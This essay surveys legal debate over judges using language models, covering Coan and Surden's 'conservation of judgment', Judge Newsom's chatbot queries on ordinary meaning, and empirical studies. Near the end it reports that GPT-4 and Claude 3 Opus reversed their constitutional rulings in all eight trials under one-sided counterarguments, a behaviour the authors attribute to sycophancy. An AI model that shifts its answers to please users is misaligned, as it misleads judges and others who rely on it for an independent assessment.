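# Andrew Coan and Harry Surden on AI and constitutional interpretation, and the debate over language models in judging

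## Coan and Surden's argument that AI cannot remove judgment from constitutional law

Andrew Coan and Harry Surden's *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* is a law review article about whether judges can use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, to interpret the United States Constitution. They conclude that the models can help a good deal but cannot eliminate the need for value judgments in hard cases. Their "law of conservation of judgment" holds that when a court removes moral or political judgment from one stage of a decision, that judgment reappears at another.

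Coan holds a chair in constitutional law at the University of Arizona and writes on federalism, executive power and constitutional interpretation. Surden was a software engineer before he went into law. He now teaches at the University of Colorado and helps direct Stanford's center for legal informatics. In 2011 he argued that some areas of law leave judges much less discretion than others and so are better suited to computers. This idea reappears in the joint article.

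Coan and Surden posted a draft on SSRN, an online repository for research papers, in November 2024, some months after a federal appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, suggested in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* that courts might consult language models on the ordinary meaning of words. Coan announced the draft on November 14 in a post of the same title on the law blog Balkinization (2024). Further posts that month included *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (2024). Lawfare published a short version, *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), on December 16, which Coan and Surden used Claude to help condense from the full 70 pages. The University of Colorado Law Review published the article in March 2025, in an issue that grew out of a conference on AI and constitutional law where Surden had given the keynote.

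### Language models, originalists and realists

A large language model produces text one word at a time, computing a likely next word from the prompt (the user's question, instructions and documents) and the words it has already produced. It learned which words are likely from billions of pages of human writing, including statutes and court decisions. Since 2017 the leading models have used a design called the transformer, which uses every word in the prompt to work out what each one means. Coan and Surden give the example of "crane", which is a machine if the earlier words were about building sites and a bird if they were about wetlands. The same mechanism lets any word in a legal question sway the answer, including words the user thought harmless. Developers also tune their models on sample answers written by people, usually add hidden instructions before the user's prompt, and build in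 some randomness, so that the same question can get different answers.

Questions about the Constitution are unusually contentious. The text is old, and it is vague on many of the points where people most disagree. Amending it takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and judges with life tenure have the last word on what it means. Originalists respond that judges should follow the text's original public meaning, which is what it would have conveyed to the American public when the country adopted it. Their most influential argument is that originalism constrains federal judges, who have no democratic warrant to impose their own values. Living constitutionalists think the meaning can develop. In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), for instance, the Supreme Court read the ban on "cruel and unusual" punishment in light of evolving standards of decency.

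Coan and Surden place this debate within an older one between formalism and realism, terms they use as rough shorthand. Formalists stress that law determines outcomes, while realists stress that it often does not, so judges must use moral and political judgment. Most living constitutionalists think this is good on balance. Some formalists, going back to Jeremy Bentham, hoped for laws so clear that a machine could apply them, an ambition the legal scholar Roscoe Pound mocked in 1908 as "mechanical jurisprudence". Corpus linguistics, the study of word meaning through searches of large text collections, had already revived that hope before ChatGPT. Calvert (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, reports that Judge John Bush of the Sixth Circuit thinks AI may eventually help judges find original public meaning.

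### The governor and the Third Amendment

To show what goes wrong with AI, Coan and Surden chose the Third Amendment, which is rarely disputed. It forbids the government to quarter a "Soldier" in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent, and in wartime allows it only as the law prescribes. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of 2024 that newer ones have long since surpassed, an identically worded question about whether the amendment bars the governor of Colorado from quartering themselves in the user's house without permission.

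GPT-4o answered that the Third Amendment does not apply because a governor is not a soldier, although other laws would probably keep the governor out. Claude 3 Opus answered that the amendment does apply because it protects against any government official. It also discussed the British Quartering Acts and a fundamental right to privacy in one's home.

The two answers differ on the meaning of "soldier". GPT-4o's takes the word literally, as a member of the armed forces. Claude's interprets it in light of the amendment's purpose, keeping the government out of people's homes, and extends it to agents of the state in general. Judges argue openly about whether text or purpose should prevail when the two conflict, but neither answer mentions that dispute. Coan and Surden find two more choices implicit in their question: whether the original or the contemporary meaning counts, and whether a judge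 should weigh the practical effects of a broad or narrow reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a catalogue of risks of this kind, calls what happened here "normative smuggling", meaning that a value choice is presented to the reader as a fact.

Coan and Surden hold that neither answer was incorrect in any straightforward sense. That seems generous to Claude, whose answer relies on a claim about case law, that the amendment "has been interpreted to apply to any agent of the government", without naming a case. A judge could check that claim, and if no court has ever said so, the answer contains a factual error, apart from its choice of method. Coan and Surden also report only one answer from each model, and because the models' output is partly random, a second try might have produced a different answer. The example still makes its point, because a judge who read only one of the answers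 would have had no hint that the other was available.

### Why judgment moves

Coan and Surden's general argument is that anyone answering a hard constitutional question must choose a method, originalist or otherwise, and settle other issues that lawyers notice less. Drawing on the legal scholar Gary Lawson, they identify three such issues: whether the person attacking a statute or the government defending it bears the burden of persuasion, how strong the proof must be, and how clear a meaning must be before it binds the judge. Two courts could agree on all the historical evidence and decide opposite ways because one presumes that statutes are valid and the other presumes liberty. For clarity, Lawrence Solum, a prominent originalist, suggests a threshold somewhere between 60 and 90 percent of the public at the time having understood the text to have a given meaning. A judge who uses 60 will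 find more binding meanings than a judge who uses 90, and facts about 1791 cannot settle which number is right.

A model cannot answer without some setting for each of these choices, which must come from the prompt or from patterns learned in training. Writing a neutral prompt is difficult. Coan and Surden imagine a Justice in a case about the Clean Air Act who asks whether the original public meaning gave Congress a general power to deal with national problems or strictly limited it to the powers the text lists. The question omits another possibility, that Congress had the listed powers plus implied ones, all to be read broadly. Another Justice could tilt the question the other way by asking whether Congress received the powers normal to any sovereign government, as Alexander Hamilton argued. A Justice who wanted to avoid influencing the answer might tell the model to frame the question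 itself from the briefs, or to pick its own version of originalism. But that Justice would still have to word the instruction, and would be choosing to rely on the model's training.

Deciding whether to use a model, and which one, also requires judgment. Anyone who delegates needs a reason to think the result will be better, and what counts as better depends on values. The law professor Courtney Cox similarly argues in a podcast conversation, Frazier and Cox (2026), that the idea of a right to a better decision, whether from a human or a machine, assumes that we know what "better" means. Coan and Surden expect that Justices would look at the results a model tends to give and delegate more if they liked them. The Justices' own values would then still influence the outcomes, in "a kind of human tail wagging the AI dog".

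The judgment has therefore moved to whoever wrote the prompt, trained the model or adopted it for the court. In their Lawfare piece, Coan and Surden attribute the limit to the nature of constitutional interpretation, not to any technical failing, so the large gains models have made since 2024 barely affect their argument.

### What courts might use a model for

Coan and Surden see a place for AI in the courts, and they arrange its possible uses by ambition. The most modest are research and editing tasks, such as explaining an unfamiliar area of law, summarizing a pile of briefs, or criticizing a draft. Next comes drafting under detailed instructions, with a human checking the result. As an experiment, they gave Claude 3 Opus a human-written introduction and an outline, and had a 10,000-word law review essay in about six hours. They estimate that the essay would have taken the two of them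 two solid weeks to write. In their view, a judge who signs an opinion drafted by a model is doing much the same thing as one who signs a law clerk's draft, so long as the judge exercises independent judgment over the instructions and the product.

Coan and Surden set these uses aside as raising no especially difficult theoretical questions. But by their own reasoning the distinction is less clear, because a summary of several dozen briefs has to leave things out, and deciding what to omit is another choice the judge does not see.

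A judge delegates more with a focused query, handing over one step of the decision and keeping the rest. Coan and Surden divide a constitutional decision into four steps: choose a method, consult the sources that the method treats as relevant, interpret the provision, and apply it to the facts. They think judges are most likely to delegate the second. An originalist might let a model's account of original public meaning settle what the provision means, while a judge who weighs many kinds of argument would go on to consider precedent and structure. In 2024, Coan and Surden thought the models were poor at sticking to what words meant in a particular year, such as 1789. A judge delegates the most by having the model decide the case, with or without specifying a method. Coan and Surden tried both in a small simulation with abortion and affirmative action cases.

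Coan and Surden think how far a court should rely on AI depends on the court. A Supreme Court Justice decides fewer than seventy cases a year, writes perhaps fifteen opinions and has four very capable clerks, and the cases reach the Court because both sides have plausible arguments. A trial judge may meet a novel constitutional question in one of two dozen motions in a single criminal case. A busy court of appeals handles tens of thousands of cases a year, a huge share of them by summary procedures that receive little attention from the judges who nominally decide them. Supreme Court precedent binds these lower courts, and most of their cases are routine, in that nearly all reasonable judges would reach the same result whatever their philosophy. A model will usually reach that result too. Fewer contested values are at stake in such cases, and the time saved is worth having. Coan and Surden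 expect the temptation to let models decide some routine matters to become "irresistible", though judges will probably keep up the appearance of independent human judgment at first.

Someone has to decide which cases are routine. Coan and Surden suggest that models might help separate easy cases from hard ones, which would delegate to the models one of the more consequential judgments in the process.

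Coan and Surden predicted that the Justices would be slow to give up decisions that bring them power and prestige. That looks right so far. According to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett has said in public that "you can trust that our opinions are not AI-generated". But the reason she gave was security, a problem that engineers might one day fix.

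### Could the total amount of judgment fall?

In a footnote, Coan and Surden concede that their comparison with matter and energy is "rough and suggestive rather than precise", and that nobody can readily quantify the normative judgment in a legal system. This concession weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. A conservation law in physics holds that a total stays constant. Without a unit of judgment, no one can tell whether the total in a court system rose, fell or stayed the same after its judges began using language models. The argument does establish that some judgment always remains in a hard case. But Coan and Surden also direct it at people who would be satisfied with reducing the role of judgment, and answering them requires the stronger claim that the total stays constant.

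The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took a middle position. He wrote that canons of interpretation "cannot eliminate, though they can diminish" uncertainty, since they are themselves general rules whose words need interpreting. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the passage in a discussion of how to write principles for AI systems. Coan and Surden seem to accept something like this elsewhere in their article, where they put legal questions on a spectrum with age limits and filing deadlines at the constrained end. A legislature that sets the drinking age at 21 makes a debatable choice once, and police and courts then apply it millions of times without making the choice again. This can be described as moving judgment to the legislature, but it also reduces the total amount of judgment, because one choice replaces many.

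If Coan and Surden are right that AI cannot remove judgment from constitutional law, a formalist still might not mind. The constraint argument for originalism holds that the people who ratified the Constitution should make the value judgments and that judges should carry them out, so it only requires moving judgment away from the judge. A court could, for example, choose a model, fix the wording of its prompts and the burden of persuasion, and publish these choices before any case came in. Its judges would exercise plenty of judgment in drawing up this protocol, but they would do so in public and without knowing which litigant it would help. A judge who writes a new prompt with the briefs already in hand cannot claim the same. The restraint would still be imperfect, because after a few years everyone would know which results the protocol tends to produce, and the judges could revise it with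 that in mind.

A little evidence suggests that settling interpretive choices in advance narrows the range of answers. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers had five models judge scenarios under 56 rules from an AI system's "constitution," a document that sets out how the system should behave. Most models favored broad readings by default, but this tendency varied by model and rule, and on a significant number of rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest. Disagreement fell when the researchers added guidance on interpretation, which is the sort of result a formalist who values constraint would hope for. But somebody had to write the guidance, as Coan and Surden would surely point out. Five models can also agree on a bad reading, and the rules were very different from the Fourteenth Amendment.

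A different experiment tests whether models can avoid an influence that affects human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a case that earlier researchers had given to professional judges and to students. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes it as a war crimes case whose defendant was sympathetic in some versions and unsympathetic in others. Sympathy influenced the professional judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent, as the students had. Prompting did not make it behave more like the judges, and Posner and Saran call it "a formalist judge, not a human judge". This seems to count against the claim that judgment is conserved, since one source of subjectivity has dropped out. Coan and Surden could reply that ignoring sympathy is itself a view about what judging is for, which the model acquired in training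 without any judge choosing it. That is a good reply, but it also shows how hard their law would be to refute, because any change in a model's behavior can be described as judgment moving elsewhere.

### Unikowsky's case for letting models decide

Coan and Surden argue most directly with Adam Unikowsky, a successful appellate lawyer and former Supreme Court clerk. In June 2024 he gave Claude 3 Opus the briefs from every merits case the Supreme Court had decided so far that term and asked it to decide each case. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024) reproduces his findings. Claude reached the Court's result in 27 of 37 cases, or 73 percent, and in the other ten Unikowsky frequently found its analysis more persuasive than the Court's. He considered it politically moderate and as insightful as a human clerk, and declared it "fully capable of acting as a Supreme Court Justice right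 now".

Before the technology existed, Volokh (2019) argued that we should accept software as a judge if it could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions and engineers could protect it from hacking, even though no human judgment lay behind its opinions. Like Unikowsky, he would assess a judge by the work product.

In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) describe another experiment that Unikowsky ran in July 2025. He had Claude Opus 4 answer the questions the Justices had asked him in a real oral argument, and he concluded that a robot would make an above-average Supreme Court advocate. Many of its answers sounded plausible, though it sometimes missed the point of a question. According to Above the Law, Justice Elena Kagan praised Claude's handling of a difficult Confrontation Clause problem in another of his experiments. When Unikowsky argued an arbitration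 case at the end of March 2026, Justice Samuel Alito asked him, "just out of curiosity", whether the Court should ask Claude to decide it, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports.

Coan and Surden write that Unikowsky understands the models far better than most lawyers and judges do, and that his advocacy will probably look like a harbinger in retrospect. But they think his enthusiasm should be tempered considerably, because many contested cases have no correct answer for a model to find. In those cases the judge's job is to choose officially among competing values, and a fluent opinion can hide that choice. Unikowsky's own test supports their argument. He counted Claude right when it agreed with the Court. In the ten cases where it disagreed, he relied on his own sense of a good decision and found its results reasonable and often better. It is hard to see how Claude could have failed under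 that scoring. The test also used 37 cases the Court had decided that term rather than a selection of hard constitutional questions.

Coan and Surden do not claim that the nine Justices do the job better than Claude would, and their argument does not show it. They state early on that this is not their main question. Human judges have biases and motives that they often cannot see in themselves, so judges and models have to be compared task by task, and Coan and Surden expect models to do better on some tasks. Someone could fully accept the law of conservation of judgment and still want a model to decide abortion cases, but they would have to argue that the model's value judgments are better than the Justices', rather than that it makes none.

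Coan and Surden also set aside whether there is something morally special about a human doing the judging. Avery (2026) addresses that question in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*. He calls bias and opacity "easy" problems because we can at least imagine what a solution would look like. The hard problem is whether law made by a machine could carry the authority of human law even if the machine's reasoning were flawless. He observes that nobody minds whether a surgeon or a robot performed an operation that went well. Law may be different, because its authority may depend on people having deliberated and given their reasons.

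## Ordinary meaning: Judge Newsom's proposal and corpus linguistics

Judge Newsom proposed a much smaller role for language models than Unikowsky did. He suggested using them to supplement the dictionary, an idea that came out of an insurance dispute about a trampoline.

### The trampoline case

James Snell ran a landscaping company in Fairhope, Alabama. The Weston family hired him to work on their yard, which included sinking their trampoline to ground level. He dug a pit, installed drainage, built retaining walls of concrete block, topped them with a decorative wooden cap, then assembled the trampoline and lowered it in. A few years later a girl fell off it and hit her face on the wood. Her father sued the Westons and then Snell, whose insurer refused to defend him. Snell's policy covered injuries only if they arose from "landscaping", a term it did not define.

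The trial court consulted dictionary definitions and ruled for the insurer. Snell appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, which decided the case in 2024. Newsom spent "hours and hours (and hours)" on the word "landscaping." Webster's limited it to altering the plant cover. Oxford added changing the contours of the land and putting in ornamental features, and a Wikipedia definition in Snell's brief covered any activity that modifies the land's visible features. Newsom could not draw a single test from these definitions. If the improvement had to be natural, walkways and accent lights would not count. If its purpose had to be aesthetic, regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement would not count. Newsom had once regraded his own yard and thought of it as landscaping. When he looked at photographs of Snell's pit and the finished trampoline,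 they did not strike him as landscaping, but he could not say why and did not want to decide on instinct.

Newsom then had a clerk ask ChatGPT, on what he calls a lark, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT defined it as altering the visible features of an area of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", with examples including paths, fences and water features. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard gave a similar definition, but its answer on the trampoline was that it depended on how broadly one defined the word and that there was "no right or wrong answer".

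The panel decided the case on Snell's insurance application, which had asked whether he did "any recreational or playground equipment construction or erection". He had ticked "No". Alabama's highest court treats an application as part of the policy, so the panel ruled for the insurer without settling what landscaping means. Newsom joined that opinion and described his experiment in a concurrence, which binds no later court. In a footnote, he said he thought the Alabama court had misread the statute about applications, because of a missing comma. ChatGPT's answer had favored Snell, but he lost on a different question of interpretation, which nobody had put to a model.

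### Newsom's reasons and worries

Newsom thinks the best reason to consult a language model is its training data. Under the ordinary-meaning rule, courts look to how people talk, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on more than 400 billion words, which he supposes ranged from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. A model should therefore be good at predicting how ordinary people use a word. He worries that it misses speech that never reaches the internet, including that of poorer communities, perhaps disproportionately minority and rural ones. He answers that much offline writing ends up online and that dictionaries have the same weakness. But one of his footnotes describes a case where the dictionary did better. In parts of the South, a "toboggan" is a stocking cap. Merriam-Webster's lists that sense, while ChatGPT gave only the sled, an omission that matters because Newsom's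 court covers Alabama and Georgia.

His second reason is that models take account of context. But he ranks hallucination, their tendency to produce false statements, among the most serious objections to using them. He expects the problem to shrink as the technology improves, and thinks it matters less for a general question about a word than for a specific question with a specific answer. That last claim seems doubtful. A judge can discover that a case is invented by looking it up, but to catch a wrong account of ordinary usage, the judge would need other evidence of usage, which is what the model was supposed to supply.

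Newsom also likes that models are cheap and available to anyone, including the ordinary people whose language is at issue. He considers them relatively transparent because a judge can publish the questions and answers, as he did in an appendix. Judges who cite dictionaries seldom explain why they picked one definition over another. But he acknowledges that AI companies do not fully disclose their training data and that it is nearly impossible to trace an answer back to it.

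Lawyers and judges might shop among models and prompts for the answer they want, or an AI company with a lawsuit of its own might tamper with the training data. Newsom answers that people already shop among dictionaries, that nobody could easily add enough text to hundreds of billions of words to affect the answers, and that asking several models would reduce the risk. Disclosure helps only if it is complete, because a judge who tried twelve prompts and published two would look as candid as Newsom.

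For his fifth reason, Newsom compares models with other empirical methods. He finds surveys of ordinary citizens impractical for courts, and he repeats the criticism that the people who compile texts for corpus linguistics have too much discretion over what to include. The last worry he considers is a slide toward "robo judges". He dismisses it because he wants model answers only as extra data points alongside dictionaries and the traditional rules for reading legal texts. He concludes with "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

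He also came to think the trampoline question was a mistake, because a model, like a dictionary, is best at reporting how people use a word and should not be used to apply the word to a set of facts. He recommended trying different prompts, reporting the full range of results, and repeating a question to see how often the answer changes. For older texts, he hoped engineers would find a way to limit a query to the usage of a given period, such as 1787 or 1868. Snell's policy dated from 2017, so historical usage was not an issue in his case.

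### "Physically restrained"

Newsom returned to the subject that September in *United States v. Deleon*, another Eleventh Circuit case (2024). Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and the federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if the robber "physically restrained" someone. The court's earlier decisions held that keeping a victim in place at gunpoint was enough, so the panel had to uphold the longer sentence. Newsom agreed that those decisions bound him but thought they were wrong.

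No reputable dictionary that Newsom knew of defined the whole phrase "physically restrained". Judges usually look up each word and combine the definitions, which works for "strictly enforced" but not for "white noise". Newsom thinks language models may be especially useful here, because they learn how people use phrases as well as single words. When he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", it described limiting someone's movement by physical force or a device. Claude gave much the same answer. When he asked Claude again, he got slightly different wording, which he said "rocked me back on my heels a little bit".

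Newsom ran what he calls a mini-experiment. He asked the free versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same question ten times each, in a new chat each time. The thirty answers varied in length, structure and number of examples. GPT-4o and Claude always mentioned physical force, means or barriers, and Gemini either did the same or gave examples such as holding, tying and locking. Newsom concluded that the answers shared a "common core", in which restraint requires tangible force, applied by bodily contact or with some device. Under that definition, pointing a gun at someone from across a counter would not count as restraint.

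The variation eventually reassured Newsom, because if you asked speakers of American English what the phrase meant, their answers would also differ in detail but agree on the core meaning. But thirty answers from three models can't be treated as answers from thirty speakers, because much of the variation comes from randomness that developers build in. Raising the setting that controls this randomness, usually called temperature, makes the answers more varied without any change in how people use English. Newsom knew about the setting, and one of his clerks repeated the question with it at zero and got essentially the same definition.

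The core is also less tidy than Newsom suggests. One of Claude's ten answers, printed in his appendix, lists "blocking their path" as a way of physically restraining someone, though blocking a path requires neither contact nor a device. Other appeals courts have upheld the longer sentence where armed robbers blocked a victim's path or the doors of a bank. Someone has to decide whether that example belongs to the core or the edge, and the decision could matter a great deal to a defendant. Miller's *Extraordinary Meaning* proposes a more systematic version of the exercise, which sorts large numbers of answers into categories in two rounds. That would make the sorting easier to inspect, but a person would still have to choose the categories.

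Newsom does not appear to have written another opinion on the subject since. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, an article for lawyers, was still discussing these two opinions in August 2026.

### Counting uses instead of asking

Corpus linguistics studies ordinary meaning by counting how a word is used in a corpus, a collection of texts that may include newspapers, novels and transcripts of speech. To study "landscaping", a researcher might choose a corpus of American English from around 2017, search for the word, and draw a random sample of 200 passages. Two people would read each passage separately and note what sort of work it describes. They might find, to use invented figures, that 150 passages are about planting, 45 about walls and patios, and five about play equipment. The researcher could publish the search, the passages and the readers' notes so that anyone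 who disagreed could redo the count.

The count is harder to interpret, because five passages in 200 might mean that people do not think of installing an in-ground trampoline as landscaping, or only that few people install them.

A post on The Volokh Conspiracy answering *Snell* defends corpus linguistics as an established discipline whose transparent, peer-reviewed methods produce evidence that others could prove wrong. It objects that Newsom gives no clear basis for claiming that models accurately map how people use words. With a corpus, by contrast, "No leap of faith is required." Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert similarly argue, according to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026), that a model's interpretations are less replicable, transparent and generalizable than corpus results. They seem clearly right about replication, at least for commercial chatbots, which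 companies update and withdraw. Newsom's complaint about discretion also applies to his own tool, since AI developers also select and filter their training texts, and outsiders can see much less of how they do it.

Coan and Surden are unimpressed by corpus linguistics for a different reason. In their view, people must still choose the sources, the relevant context and the definitions, apply the result to a case, and separately justify using the method at all. They also think it offers less than a language model, because a corpus search mostly gives statistics about usage, whereas a model can explain what a provision would have communicated to a particular audience in a particular setting. That explanation is more useful to a judge if it is right, but it doesn't come with the passages the judge would need to check it.

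### Generative interpretation

Several of Newsom's ideas came from Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, whose 2024 article *Generative Interpretation* proposed using language models to work out what disputed contract terms mean. They tested the approach on five contract scenarios and used machine-written paraphrases of the prompts to check whether the answers changed. Newsom credits them with suggesting that users report their prompts and ask for a confidence level with each answer, so that a court can tell a clear term from an ambiguous one. He disagrees with their asking models to apply the contract to the facts and identify who should win.

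As Purushothama and colleagues present it, Arbel and Hoffman's defense is that a model does not have to be perfectly accurate to be useful, so long as it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. This argument is more persuasive for contracts than for most legal texts. The parties to a contract usually wrote it fairly recently, and they could agree in advance on a model and a prompt, which was impossible for the people who ratified the Third Amendment.

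### A narrower question

Coan and Surden cite *Snell* as a "much more tentative and limited" proposal than Unikowsky's. They criticize what they call the naïve view, in which a judge gives a model the Constitution, the precedents and the facts and treats its answer as objective. They say that several judges they have met hold opinions close to it. Newsom rejects that view outright, and Coan and Surden accept a model's answer as one piece of information about plain meaning. They also share his concern about older texts.

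Ordinary meaning is a narrower question than constitutional interpretation because much of the argument about method is already settled. Alabama law makes ordinary meaning the test for insurance policies, so Newsom did not have to choose a theory of interpretation before he asked about landscaping. In a hard constitutional case, the judges may disagree about that choice. The question of ordinary meaning also has something like a right answer. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in oral argument that the most useful way to settle such questions would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. A poll could show what most people think "landscaping" covers, but not whether a court should judge cruel punishments by the standards of 1791 or of today.

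The conservation of judgment argument still applies to the decisions a poll leaves to the court. Suppose 60 of the 100 speakers said that Snell's work was not landscaping. A court would have to decide whether 60 was enough or whether the word was ambiguous, and the *Snell* panel was ready to read an ambiguous term in the policyholder's favor. The panel also had to decide who bore the burden of proof. It placed the burden on Snell because the clause limited his coverage from the start rather than taking away coverage he already had. Knowing more about English would not help with either decision, but the law had largely settled both, so Newsom had little room to bring in his own values. Coan and Surden's argument is therefore correct, but it is not much of an objection to using models to find ordinary meaning. The more pressing worry is that the models' answers may not match how people read.

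### Whether models read as people do

Newsom assumes that a model trained on billions of ordinary sentences can report the patterns in them. The linguist Brandon Waldon and several co-authors dispute this. The objection, as Purushothama and colleagues (including Waldon) explain it, is that using a word and describing how people use it are different abilities. A chatbot asked for the meaning of "landscaping" probably draws more on dictionary entries, textbooks and online discussions about words than on the many sentences in which someone mentions hiring a landscaper. If so, Newsom was consulting something closer to a blend of dictionaries than to a survey of speakers. Waldon and his co-authors also tried to elicit the opposite judgment by making small changes to Newsom's two questions, and succeeded. They think judges could still use models in ways that do not depend on the models having good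 judgment.

*Prompting from the bench* tests the matter on a larger scale, using 138 short insurance disputes based on real policies. More than 1,300 American speakers of English had judged these disputes in an earlier study, with about 30 judgments for each. In one dispute, a policy covers damage to "car accessories", and a minor accident breaks the driver's GPS unit. The researchers asked 15 models whether ordinary speakers would consider the driver covered, and measured how strongly each model leaned toward yes or no. They also phrased each question in nine ways, for instance by reversing "yes or no" or by asking whether the driver was *not* covered.

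Most of the models did badly. Three gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute produced the same judgment under all nine wordings. That figure overstates the models' inconsistency, because some of the wordings are confusing. People might well make mistakes too if asked "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", and the earlier study had not tested these variants on them. GPT-4 was much more consistent than the others, giving the same judgment on at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

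GPT-4 also came closest to the human readers. On the plain question, its leaning toward yes or no accounted for 60 percent of the variation in how many people thought the policyholder was covered. The next best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, reached 52 percent, and no other passed 50. With the cutoff between yes and no set to fit the human answers, GPT-4 predicted the majority's view in 83 percent of disputes, while always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61 percent. Some of its misses were large. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through her floor. GPT-4 was nearly certain that her coverage for water from an "internal source" applied, but only 17 percent of people agreed.

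Purushothama and colleagues consider an error rate of one in six disqualifying, but whether it is depends on how often judges are wrong about the same thing. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez asked models about the language of real cases and compared the results with the judges' conclusions. The models predicted what most people would understand as well as judges using dictionaries and the traditional canons did, but no better. By Purushothama and colleagues' account, GPT-4's answers agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78 percent of his items. If judges do about as well, a model is no worse a guide than current practice, although the finding is little evidence of whether a judge who consults both the model and the traditional tools will do better than one who consults only one of them. The model would help most where it errs on different cases from the judge.

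Most of the 15 models were small, and all are now old. Petersen and co-authors later tested GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed. Its reasoning version gave fairly consistent answers when the wording changed, but those answers still did not match human judgments well. So a court could get the same answer from a model every time and still be wrong about what ordinary people think.

The most favorable result comes from Kruse (2026), who had GPT-4o simulate each of the 2,835 participants in an earlier study of what counts as a "vehicle", using realistic demographic details. The simulated and real answers showed no statistically significant difference. Kruse proposes such simulations as a practical alternative to corpus methods, which need experts, and has built an "Ordinary Meaning Bot" with a locked prompt, which would make prompt shopping harder. But the test covered only one word,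 and the earlier study was published in 2020, so its results may have been in GPT-4o's training data, a concern that Kruse addresses.

Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for Ordinary Meaning*, had used the same survey as a benchmark for an earlier model. Some of their prompts failed, and they found the best one by comparing the model's answers with the survey responses. A judge interpreting a new word has no such survey for choosing a prompt, and if one existed, the judge could cite it instead of asking a model.

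## Whether the models' answers hold steady

Coan and Surden asked chatbots to decide two of the most divisive constitutional cases of recent years, then challenged the answers with counterarguments. Newsom had used chatbots for the narrower task of interpreting a word and a phrase.

### The abortion and affirmative action simulation

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court considered whether all bans on elective abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb, are unconstitutional. It overruled *Roe v. Wade* and ended the constitutional right to abortion. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court considered whether to overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a 2003 decision that let universities consider race in admissions.

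Coan and Surden put both questions to GPT-4, through ChatGPT, and to Claude 3 Opus. They told each model that it was a Supreme Court Justice and asked for a three-page opinion that opened with a clear yes or no. They also asked each model to follow the law as it stood on June 1, 2022, shortly before *Dobbs*.

They did this four times, in separate conversations, and changed only the description of the Justice. The first version named no method. The second described a liberal living constitutionalist like William Brennan or Thurgood Marshall. The third, a few words long, described a Justice committed to original public meaning. The fourth described the same commitment, but original meaning would bind the Justice only if at least 75 percent of the public at the time would have recognized it. Otherwise, the Justice could consider precedent, constitutional structure, prudence and moral reasoning.

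The two models gave the same answer every time, so each entry below stands for both.

| Description of the Justice | Are all pre-viability bans on elective abortion unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule *Grutter*? |
|---|---|---|
| No method | Yes | No |
| Liberal living constitutionalist | Yes | No |
| Originalist, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalist, long description | Yes | Yes |

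The last entry on *Grutter* is in doubt. Coan and Surden's results table has "Yes" for both models. But in their discussion they write that, under the long description, both models found the original meaning indeterminate on both questions and adhered to precedent, which would make the answer "No". The article does not resolve the conflict, so it is unclear whether the two versions of originalism led to different results in both cases or only in the abortion case.

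Coan and Surden call the agreement between the models impressive. They had expected the models to follow precedent when given no method, because a system that predicts likely words tends to favor what is already established. A simpler explanation is that the prompt required the models to apply the law of June 2022, when the abortion precedents and *Grutter* still stood.

Given the short originalist description, the models reached the same results as the real Court, whose opinions may have been in their training data. Coan and Surden find the answer on affirmative action odd, because most scholars who have studied the matter think affirmative action is consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment. They suggest that the models had learned to associate originalism with political conservatism. If so, a judge who asked what the amendment originally meant would have received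 something closer to a prediction of how conservative judges vote.

The models' answers changed with the method, as they should have, because a model that wrote the same opinion for Justice Brennan and for an originalist would be ignoring its instructions. The result still supports the conservation of judgment, because serious originalists could accept either description of originalism, and whoever chose between them also chose the outcome on abortion.

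### Why the models reversed themselves

Coan and Surden then sent each model standard counterarguments to each of its answers. Both models reversed their answers in all eight cases. (The article names GPT-4 in describing the test but GPT-4o in reporting the reversals.) Coan and Surden consider this the warning sign in their results and attribute it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer its user seems to want.

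The only set of counterarguments that Coan and Surden print, against the living constitutionalist's answer on abortion, is one-sided, listing points against abortion rights and none in favor. The points include that people who have relied on *Roe* "can simply change their approach to sex and contraception" and that abortion "is not a right deeply rooted in American history and traditions". The set ends with an instruction to "rewrite your decision". A model that followed this instruction would probably change its answer whether or not it was sycophantic.

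A better test would have included the replies to these points, as the briefs in a real case do. Coan and Surden could also have sent the model arguments *for* the answer it had just given, followed by the same instruction to rewrite. If the model had still reversed its answer, the instruction would have been the likely cause.

The difference between obedience and sycophancy may not matter much to a judge, since neither kind of model offers an independent check on the judge's views. The model also dropped its assigned role. Several of the counterarguments, such as how widely states outlawed abortion when the country adopted the Fourteenth Amendment, would carry little weight with a Justice like Brennan.

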